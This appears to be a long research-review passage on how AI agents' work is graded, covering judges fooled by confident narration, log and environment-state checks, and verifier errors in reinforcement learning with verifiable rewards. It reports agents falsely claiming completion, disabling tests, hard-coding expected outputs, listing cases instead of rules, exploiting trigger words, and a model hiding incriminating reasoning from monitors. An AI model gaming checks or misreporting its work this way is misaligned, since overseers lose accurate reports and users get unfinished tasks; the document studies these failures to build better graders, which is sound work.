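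The judges in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The narration was also written to deceive, whereas agents normally write their own. In a smaller test that came closer to practice, two agents attempted the same 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. Training that used such a judge for its reward would favour the confident style.

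A grader could ignore the reasoning text, but it would lose evidence. Some of the worst cases in the Transluce study were clear because the agent had written that it shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it. Such an admission deserves more weight than a claim of success, since the agent gains nothing from it. Sauron's instructions similarly allow the investigator to use the agent's statements as leads, but not to mark an action as done because the agent wrote that it was.

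Agents may admit misconduct in their reasoning text less often. This text becomes less dependable as evidence when training rewards or penalises what it contains, because a model can learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep the behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to put incriminating information there, though the overview does not attribute these changes to such training. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Even so, a grader that relies on agents to write down their misconduct has less evidence to use with Astra than with Sol.

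### Which kinds of gaming a log exposes

Logs work best for catching false claims that an action was completed. If the agent says it ran the tests but the harness recorded no test run, the claim is false, and a grader that checks each claim against the record will nearly always catch it. Claims about results are harder to check, because the agent may have run a test that proves nothing.

Logs also expose most concealed failures, if the failures left some sign in a command or its output. Discarded error messages are gone, but the log still contains the command that discarded them, and a grader can treat that command as a warning. Failures that left no sign, like the commands that hung without returning, stay hidden.

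Logs reduce the problem of check-specific shortcuts by helping a grader distinguish a retrieved or hard-coded answer from original work, which tests can't do. The grader still has to decide which routes to an answer are legitimate, and the score changes only if that decision is factored in. Cursor's audit, for example, did not by itself change the 87.1% score. Logs also expose tampering, as with the review requirement, as long as the agent can't alter them.

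Logging everything may lead agents to do more work for show. An agent gains nothing from reassuring commentary along the way if its grader looks only at the final result, but it might if the grader reads everything. The narration experiment suggests that agents get little credit for displays of careful thought and a lot for invented progress, so checking claims against the record removes most of the incentive. However, staged evidence like Luu's video can survive a superficial check.

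Logging does not solve the problem of persuasive errors, because the log of a flawed proof contains the same false step, perhaps after several pages of equally convincing reasoning.

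## Inspecting the environment after the run

Many tasks require an agent to change something, such as cancelling an order, saving a file or getting a server running. A grader can often check whether the change happened by inspecting the environment after the run, without following the agent's steps. To do this, the grader needs a record of the environment before the run, the environment as the agent left it, and a list of conditions that the task implies.

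### Turning a task into conditions

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a system that writes such checks automatically, and their notation is convenient. T is the task as stated. E₀ is the initial state of the environment, with all its files and data. τ is the trajectory of the agent's attempt. E_f is the final state, which results from carrying out τ on E₀. (The letter E has nothing to do here with the estimation errors E⁺ and E⁻ of the earlier model.)

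Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, use state checks to select training examples for a tool-using model. They write success as a product of yes/no conditions, which in the same notation is

success = v₁(τ, E_f) · v₂(τ, E_f) · … · v_J(τ, E_f).

Each v_j is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the run fails if any condition is unmet. E₀ doesn't appear in the formula because every attempt at a task starts from the same saved snapshot, and whoever writes the conditions can rely on its contents.

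Suppose a customer has two open orders in an online shop's database: order 1041, headphones for $80, and order 1042, a lamp for $35. The customer asks the shop's agent to cancel the headphones and refund the card. The table lists three conditions and the results of applying them to three runs.

| Condition | Agent does nothing and replies "Cancelled and refunded" | Agent cancels both orders and refunds the headphones | Agent does what the customer asked |
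| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1041 has the status "cancelled" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| There is exactly one refund for order 1041, of $80, to the original card | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every other order and payment is the same as in E₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that does nothing fails because none of the conditions depends on its reply. Grading from the database therefore comes close to satisfying Lang and colleagues' assumption that observations don't depend on what the agent says.

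The cancelled lamp order shows why the grader needs the initial state, E₀. A cancelled order looks normal in the final state alone, because customers often cancel orders. But the order was still open in E₀, so comparing the two states shows that somebody cancelled it during the run.

A badly chosen task can also reward an idle agent. If the task involves an order that was already cancelled and refunded, all three conditions hold before the agent does anything, and an agent that just replies "Done" gets full marks. Yuan and colleagues' system regenerates any task whose target change is already present in E₀. Zhang and colleagues run each new verifier on the untouched initial state, and if that state passes, their system gets one chance to rewrite the verifier. The product rule also helps, because a score based on the share of conditions met would give the lying agent in the table a third of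 the marks for leaving everything else alone.

Nearly every run would fail the third condition if it were applied literally, because databases also update timestamps, session records and counters automatically. Yuan and colleagues remove such details before comparing final states. Someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, and the grader can't detect side effects that appear only in those details.

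The conditions also have to refer to the right part of the state. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on small web-interface tasks. In one task, the page shows three similar tables labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts, and the agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros and click "Apply". The check requires both filters on the Invoices table, no filters on the other two, and a click on the Invoices table's "Apply" button. An agent that selects the right filters but never applies them fails, although a screenshot taken at that moment might look fine. Each task's specification also lists near misses that must not count as success.

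### How far agents' reports depart from the state

When the log and the state both bear on a requirement, Zhang and colleagues rely on the state, because an agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything. In one of their customer-service tasks, a verifier written without this rule passed a run because the dialogue contained the customer's date of birth. The verifier that followed the rule failed the same run because the database had no record of an identity check.

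An agent's account can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to mislead. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to rename some files with a preinstalled tool. The agent noticed that the tool's program looked suspicious, tested it on copies of the files in a directory it called a "sandbox", rejected it and renamed the files itself. The evaluator still found ten junk files in the real workspace, because copying the inputs had not restricted where the program could write.

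Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, measured how accurately agents report their own progress. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and required the agent to end every message with a tag for the stage it had reached: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. To find the true stage at each message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh environment and read the resulting state. The table shows how often the tags were correct in telecom support tasks.

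| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The column for reports before acting is the easiest, because the state doesn't show whether an agent is gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as correct. Astra's figures were calculated after removing a data format wrapper from its replies. The strict scoring rejected that wrapper, so Astra would otherwise have scored zero throughout.

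Most of the errors understated progress. In the five model deployments that were weakest mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. Astra's wrong tags after completion presumably did little more than make a user wait. So the result is good evidence that a grader shouldn't treat agents' reports as a description of the state, even when nothing rewards a false report, though it is poor evidence that agents exaggerate their progress.

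Premature claims of completion matter more, because many agent frameworks end the run when the model reports that it is done. In one run, the agent was supposed to restore a customer's connection to at least 200 megabits per second. It reported that it was done when the speed was 27.5, and the software ended the run.

In a separate set of scripted scenarios, Wang and colleagues also deliberately induced false completion reports by withdrawing a tool that the agent needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system. The rate of false reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. Some of these reports may just mean that the agent regarded its own part as finished. A grader can't tell this from the report alone, but checking the state shows that the task is unfinished, whatever the agent meant.

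### What access to the environment adds to a grader

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested language models as graders in two conditions. In one, the model read the record of a run. In the other, the same model could also use tools, including tools to explore a live copy of the environment, which the researchers had rebuilt by replaying the agent's actions. The 516 runs came from 155 tasks in web search, file systems and databases, and office software. (In the search tasks, the "environment" was the web, so they test fact-checking more than state inspection.)

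With access, the F1 score of GPT-5 mini rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.64 to 0.77. The gains were largest for PowerPoint tasks (0.31 and 0.25) and smallest for Postgres database tasks (0.02 and 0.06). A likely reason is that database commands and their results already appear in the record as text, while a series of mouse clicks shows little about the slide it produced.

Access to the environment improved grading about as much as using a much better model. Gemini 3 Pro, the best grader without tools, scored 0.75, between the two smaller models with tools. Giving the grader more turns in the environment also improved its verdicts, most clearly when the turn limit had been low. More reasoning helped less reliably, as GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 at medium effort and 0.74 at high.

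*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for agents that operate phones and desktop computers. After the run, the grader first explores the device to find out which apps are installed and where they keep their data. It then writes a list of requirements and checks each one through the screen, the files and the apps' databases. Confirmation from data in permanent storage is enough for it to mark a requirement as met, but it needs two separate refutations to mark one as unmet. It can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but never as proof that a requirement is met. If no requirement has failed but at least one remains undecided, the grader abstains.

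Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler graders that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. One received only the instruction and the final screenshot. The other wrote a script for each task, with full access to the device, and ran it once. The table gives each grader's accuracy, with the share of failed runs it marked as successful in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA |
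| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% (15.4%) | 82.4% (16.9%) | 90.5% (7.7%) |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% (27.9%) | 75.9% (25.9%) | 79.5% (13.9%) |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% (24.8%) | 76.9% (21.7%) | 86.4% (5.4%) |

The generated scripts had complete access but still passed about as many failed runs as the screenshot grader did. A script written without first inspecting the environment relies on a guess about where an app stores its data, so it may query the wrong place.

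VeriCUA abstained on 18–30% of runs, and the table counts each abstention as a verdict of failure. On ScienceBoard the agent failed about 76% of the tasks, so a grader that marked every run as a failure would be right about 76% of the time. VeriCUA does much better than that, but it marked only 60% of the successful runs there as successful. When it did reach a verdict, it was right in 95.1% of cases on AndroidWorld, 88.7% on OSWorld and 91.6% on ScienceBoard.

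A cleaner comparison changed only what VeriCUA could read. When it could read only the screen on AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict in 45% of runs and its accuracy was 77.0%, slightly below that of the simple screenshot grader. When it could also read stored data, it reached a verdict in 82% of runs and its accuracy rose to 90.5%. It passed three failed runs in both conditions. Stored data therefore helped mostly by letting VeriCUA decide runs that it could not decide from the screen, and Sun and colleagues traced every additional correct decision to a file or an app's database.

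In one AndroidWorld run, the agent had to record one video and reported success. Both simpler graders passed it, but VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found that the agent had recorded three clips, and rejected the claim. The phone may already hold other videos, so the software saves a copy of the apps' storage before each run to allow new videos to be counted separately. In another run, both simpler graders failed the agent, but the playback database showed that it had queued the songs in the requested order. Across the three benchmarks, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports.

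The agents in both studies had no training against these graders, so the results show how well state inspection works on ordinary failures. They may overstate how well it works on an agent that has learned which parts of the environment a grader checks.

### Harm that the final state doesn't show

Two runs can end in the same state even if the agent behaved very differently in each. For example, the agent that switched off a review requirement for a few seconds left the settings as it had found them. Other effects fall outside the snapshot. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs a third-party package whose installation script secretly sends the user's credentials to a stranger. The log contains an ordinary install command and a success message, and the project's files are as they should be. The only evidence is in the records of the server that received the credentials.

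Feng and colleagues therefore supply that server. Their benchmark contains 212 coding tasks with built-in hazards. The test environments include fake credentials and local servers to receive them, and they log events as they happen, so an effect leaves a trace even if the final state doesn't show it. This works for the channels the evaluators thought of.

For everything else, if the evidence about safety is missing or the program that looks for harm fails, the benchmark treats the outcome as unresolved and gives the agent no credit for safety. This is because a credential in the server's records is enough to prove a leak, but an empty record proves there was none only if the recording worked and covered every way a credential could get out.

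Even a complete record without harm can mean that the agent was incapable of causing any. For example, an agent can't leak anything by installing the package if it can't install it. Each hazardous task therefore has a harmless twin, and a task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code harness, met this requirement on 92.0% of the tasks. On 20.9% of those tasks, it caused verified harm in at least one of four attempts.

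A grader also has to know what harm would look like. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, took graders designed to judge whether a task was complete, gave them general safety criteria, and had them judge whether agents had acted safely on a computer. Those that could explore the environment were better than screenshot graders at judging completion, with F1 scores of 0.65–0.69 against at most 0.57. At detecting unsafe runs they reached only 0.29–0.42, while the best screenshot grader reached 0.69. (The graders with live access had to judge fresh runs, so the two groups didn't see identical behaviour.)

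In one case, an agent converted a receipt to PDF by uploading it to an outside service. A grader with full access to the computer missed the privacy risk. Chen and colleagues' own grader first lists the risks specific to the task, without using any tools, and then looks for evidence. It flagged the upload and found the evidence in stored screenshots. Its overall score was 0.75, which fell to 0.53 without the separate step of listing risks.

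If a developer scores a run as a failure whenever the grader cannot tell whether the task was completed, good work can lose credit. An agent trained on such scores has a reason to leave conspicuous proof behind, whether or not the user wants it. Sun and colleagues have their grader abstain in these cases so that training data need not include labels that lack evidence, but the agent then learns nothing from the tasks that are hardest to inspect.

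### Goals without a trace and conditions that are too strict

Some requirements don't affect the environment's state. The shop in the example might require its agent to ask for confirmation before it cancels an order, but the database is the same whether or not the agent asks. Because the conditions v_j can also depend on τ, a grader can check the log for the question. When a task consists entirely of explaining a contract or recommending a treatment, only the conversation changes, so a grader can't tell good advice from bad by comparing E₀ with E_f.

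When no available evidence is relevant to a requirement, Zhang and colleagues have their system mark it as unchecked instead of inventing a substitute. This makes the verdict easier to interpret, but an agent trained on it could neglect the unchecked requirement without being penalized.

The opposite fault is a condition that is stricter than the task requires. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by construction. Veritas still had the best overall agreement with the official verdicts among the eight systems that Zhang and colleagues compared using the same underlying model. Human-written verifiers for the same benchmark more often erred by accepting wrong solutions.

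Multiplying conditions together makes a check stricter, because a run that fails one condition fails the whole check. Ten conditions that each wrongly fail a good run 2% of the time, independently, would together reject about 18% of good runs. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they removed two of their system's principles, which were to judge only required outcomes and to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. On τ²-bench, the system then wrote more conditions and rejected more correct runs. Its agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

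Such errors often come from a domain's unstated rules. One generated verifier failed a correct airline booking because the booking included a free bag, which the customer's membership allowed. Checks written by experts also contain errors. On OSWorld, VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the official state checks had failed, and Sun and colleagues attributed about 18 of these disagreements to errors in the official checks.

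Loosening a condition also admits more work that only resembles success. In one scientific task, the agent had to write a program that locates damage in a plate. The program was part of the final state, so a verifier could run it. One verifier tested only whether the program ran and returned an answer in the right form, and it accepted a placeholder that always answered "the centre". Veritas's verifier put damage at known points, ran the program to see whether it found them, and rejected the placeholder.

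### What an agent can still gain

Inspecting the environment's final state nearly eliminates the reward for falsely claiming to have completed a task, as long as the claim is about something the environment stores. The evaluator grades the stored state and ignores the agent's report. False claims about how the agent worked, such as saying it checked the total twice, are as easy to make as before.

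For the same reason, concealing a failure gains the agent little. In the CUDA example, a grader who inspected the machine would see that the software is missing, even if the agent had hidden the error messages. But if the failed attempt left no trace on the machine, the grader would still need the log to find out whether the agent had tried.

Checking the environment's final state also gives an agent less incentive to do work for show than grading from logs does, because a long progress report doesn't change the database. The incentive returns only where unresolved runs lose credit or the conditions being checked require unnecessary output.

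If the comparison of the environment's initial state, E₀, with its final state, E_f, covers the tests and settings, and the checker runs where the agent can't alter it, the comparison catches any tampering the agent leaves in place. It misses changes the agent reverses before the final snapshot.

A persuasive error is harder to pass off when it contradicts stored data, as when a report gives a total that the account data don't support. But if the error is a flaw in a proof, inspecting the environment confirms only that the proof file exists.

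The largest remaining gap is shortcuts that satisfy the check without doing the task as intended. A copied bug fix leaves the same code behind as an original one, and a placeholder can satisfy any condition that doesn't test its behaviour. Once a program turns the results of these checks into a reward, training will favour whatever satisfies the conditions as written.

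## Rewards computed by programs

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier decides which of a model's attempts earn a reward. The developer gathers tasks with checkable answers, has the model attempt each one several times, and runs the verifier on every attempt. Training then makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. In mathematics, the verifier usually extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. In programming, it runs unit tests, which call the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. For proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that every step follows. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and note that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

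When a program computes the reward, an agent can't earn more by impressing the grader. A unit test gives the same result whether the agent's closing message is modest, boastful or false. But the developer has to define success in a form that a program can check, and an agent can still appear to succeed without doing so if the check is incomplete. For example, if the tests for a sorting function use three lists, a function that recognises those lists and returns stored answers earns the same reward as one that sorts.

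A verifier's errors correspond directly to the two estimation errors that Lang and colleagues describe. Accepting work that fails the intended task (an accepted error) is an overestimate, and rejecting correct work (a false rejection) is an underestimate.

### Scoring attempts against each other

Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The model produces a group of G attempts with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and each attempt gets an advantage:

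A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two of the eight attempts in a group pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

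The formula contains only the verdicts, so the reason an attempt passed does not affect its advantage. On a hard task, seven honest attempts may fail while an eighth, which hard-codes the expected output, passes. GRPO then pushes the model strongly towards hard-coding and slightly away from honest attempts. Once the model hard-codes every time, the whole group passes, so the advantages are all zero and do not correct the behaviour.

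### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a shortcut that requires neither tampering nor leaked answers. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the labels, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". Others disguised the list as a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has any of several particular cars.

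The researchers compared two verifiers:

- The extensional verifier applies the model's answer to the given trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. A list passes.
- The isomorphic verifier first renames all the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other attributes alone. A rule about red cars still works. A list that mentions train 0 fails, because no train has that name any more.

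An answer that passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one counts as a shortcut. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest tier. The last column of the table is the sum of shortcuts and genuine solutions.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks solved with a genuine rule | Hardest tasks that pass the extensional check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
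| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% | 1% |

On the hardest tasks, the extensional check would rank GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5, although nano found almost no rules. More reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to solve more tasks but also to take more shortcuts.

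Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in any model without RLVR training and conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison between models is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, and the OLMo-3 models produced none despite RLVR training. (OLMo-3.1, which had a longer run of the same training, did produce some.)

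Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model identically except that one got its reward from the extensional verifier and the other from the isomorphic one. In the extensional run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero. So the choice of verifier produced the shortcut, at least in one small model on one benchmark.

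Renaming prevents this shortcut, but it is still possible to pass without finding the rule. A list of each eastbound train's full description, instead of its name, would pass as long as no westbound train matched one of the descriptions.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a flawed verifier makes a model worse. They call an accepted error a hack and follow two quantities during training. The acceptance p is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. The hacked share q is the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong. (These are not the p and q of the installation examples.) To keep the analysis simple, they assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct response. The probabilities of a correct response and of a hack are then

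p_G = p(1 − q) and p_H = pq.

The average reward equals the acceptance rate p, regardless of how many accepted responses are correct and how many are hacked. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward curve looks excellent, but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

Differentiating p_G with respect to training time t gives

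dp_G/dt = (1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt.

While reward is rising, correctness therefore falls exactly when p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt. The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. Both sides change as the model changes, so correctness can improve and then decline.

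To explain what makes q grow, Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The average direction for accepted responses is s_G + q(s_H − s_G), since hacks make up a share q of them. Training moves the parameters towards this average and away from s_N, at a speed proportional to p(1 − p). The odds of a hack against a correct response, p_H/p_G, then change as follows:

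d/dt log(p_H/p_G) = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive. Its two terms are the two sources of growth.

**Hack bias** is the term containing q. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

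**Correctness-to-hack leakage** is the other term. It is positive when the changes that help the model produce correct responses instead of rejected ones help it produce hacks even more. For example, a coding model may learn to study the visible tests closely because this helps it write correct code, but close study may help even more with hard-coding the tests' expected values. If leakage is negative enough, it outweighs the bias and the hacked share shrinks.

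In simulations of simple one-step decision problems, the results depended heavily on the initial hacked share. At 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct ending and a wrong beginning. After training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They built this task to invite hacking and had already taught the model to hack some of the time, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how common such hacking is.

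### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that even a very complete record of training isn't enough to catch this. The record they consider includes every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The argument compares two possible worlds with the same model, verifier and training algorithm. In one, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted responses are wrong. Training depends only on the verdicts, not on correctness, so both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm based on the records alone will therefore go off equally often with or without hacks.

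The record can't identify which accepted responses are hacks, even when some are known to be. For any accepted response, there is a world consistent with the record in which it is correct and another in which it is a hack. Any method of labelling it from the record alone has at least an even chance of being wrong in one of them. Nor can any adjustment to training that uses only the record guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses. Swapping the two groups would leave the record unchanged, so an adjustment that suppresses hacks in one world suppresses correct responses in the other. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't remove either limit.

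But the record includes the text of each response, so a person can add the missing information by reading a logged answer and judging whether it is correct. If they find a list of trains where a rule should be and mark the answer wrong, they rule out every possible world in which it is correct. A program that applies a different standard, such as the isomorphic verifier, can do the same. Moya and colleagues get these judgements from audits and use them to correct the training.

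The theorem is also a worst-case result. It covers every way of labeling programs correct or incorrect that fits the verdicts, including absurd ones in which a blank program is correct. Developers usually know enough about a task to rule those out, but that knowledge also comes from outside the record.

### How often real verifiers are wrong

The verifiers that developers use for coding tasks are often wrong, even after careful preparation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 to avoid unfair tests. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%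 of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. The rest had miscellaneous faults.

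The 59.4% applies only to the sample, which consisted of problems on which a strong model struggled, and flawed tests are one reason a model might struggle. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The flawed tests mostly reject correct solutions, but unreasonable tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning text included details of the software's release notes that helped it guess an unstated parameter name.

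OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The news site NeuronFeed says the estimate applies to the 731 tasks in the public set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading, and reports that OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement. These faults are separate from the leaked solutions that Cursor found in the same benchmark.

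Wrong solutions that pass the tests are harder to find, because nobody investigates a solution that passed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately wrong patches that might still pass. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, wrong patches passed on 4 of 16 tasks with a single try at each. The samples are small, and all 14 weak SWE-bench tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve software projects.

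Rajan also found that 134 submitted models scored about 14 percentage points higher on the weak tasks than on others of similar rated difficulty. This could mean that models often pass the weak tasks with wrong solutions. But all the models attempted the same 14 weak tasks, which may have been easier than rated, and adding more models doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, whether a verifier mostly rejects good work or accepts bad work depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. One study re-examined 226,000 answers that such programs had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, often with different formatting or notation. Language models used as verifiers mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct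 answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language-model judges have approved a response containing only a colon.

Proof checkers such as Lean are probably the most reliable verifiers, but even they can certify only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement means what the person who set the problem intended.

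### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of how accepted errors affect training. In one, RLVR is robust to these errors, and any hacking comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, RLVR amplifies hacking. Gupta and Joshi reconcile many of the conflicting results by separating random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response.

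Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong response and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so being correct is worth

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With both error rates at 20%, that advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Training slows but still goes in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. At 50%, the advantage is zero, and the model learned nothing. But a different model in the same study collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

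A model can learn to cause systematic errors in a verifier, but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific faults to an otherwise perfect verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Moderate random errors | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
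| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Rises more slowly, as the model first learns to avoid the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing the word "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing the word "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

The two trigger words affected accuracy differently because the model picked up a different habit with each. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answers and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. Since every such answer earned the full reward, training gave little incentive to improve, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, against 85.6% with a sound verifier. With "python", the model began writing code that it couldn't run and inventing the output. These answers also earned the full reward, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

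The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A fault that is very rare at first can still become dominant once the model finds it. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more errors, caused only a stall. How often the model already produced the trigger and how much advantage the trigger brought mattered more, according to Gupta and Joshi. One trigger that worked only half the time never became common.

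Some wrong answers that a test accepts do little harm. When researchers trained a model on short programming tasks with leaky tests, the training reward was inflated by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed and the accepted errors didn't become more common over 800 steps. But a leaky test can do serious harm if the model finds a behaviour that exploits the leak across many tasks. This evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a model from the same family, Qwen.

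### Testing a verifier before training on it

A verifier's average error rate is a poor measure of the risk, so developers need to look for specific faults before training starts. The most direct way is to attack the verifier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this with fuzzing, a standard software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to find defects. If a coding verifier accepts a printed message as proof of correctness, for instance, fuzzing should reveal the fault before any model learns to print the message.

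Rajan's deliberately wrong patches serve the same purpose, and he also tried to repair the weak tests. A language model wrote new tests to block each wrong patch, and a second model judged that they fixed 10 of 11 tasks. But the known correct solutions failed 65 of the 105 new tests, because those tests contained bugs or checked for the wrong behaviour. If used for training, they would have rejected correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. Rajan then added a step that discarded any test the correct solution failed and had the model try again. This fixed 9 of the 11 tasks, though a model still judged whether the remaining tests would block the wrong patches.

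Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict how a verifier would affect a model. To be able to calculate the true score of any answer exactly, they used access rules that allow or block an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. The true score rewards citing the relevant features and penalises citing others.

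Before training, the researchers measured each flawed verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations of known quality. They also recorded whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. Then they trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error before training | Verifier's score after training | True score after training |
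| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true score | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
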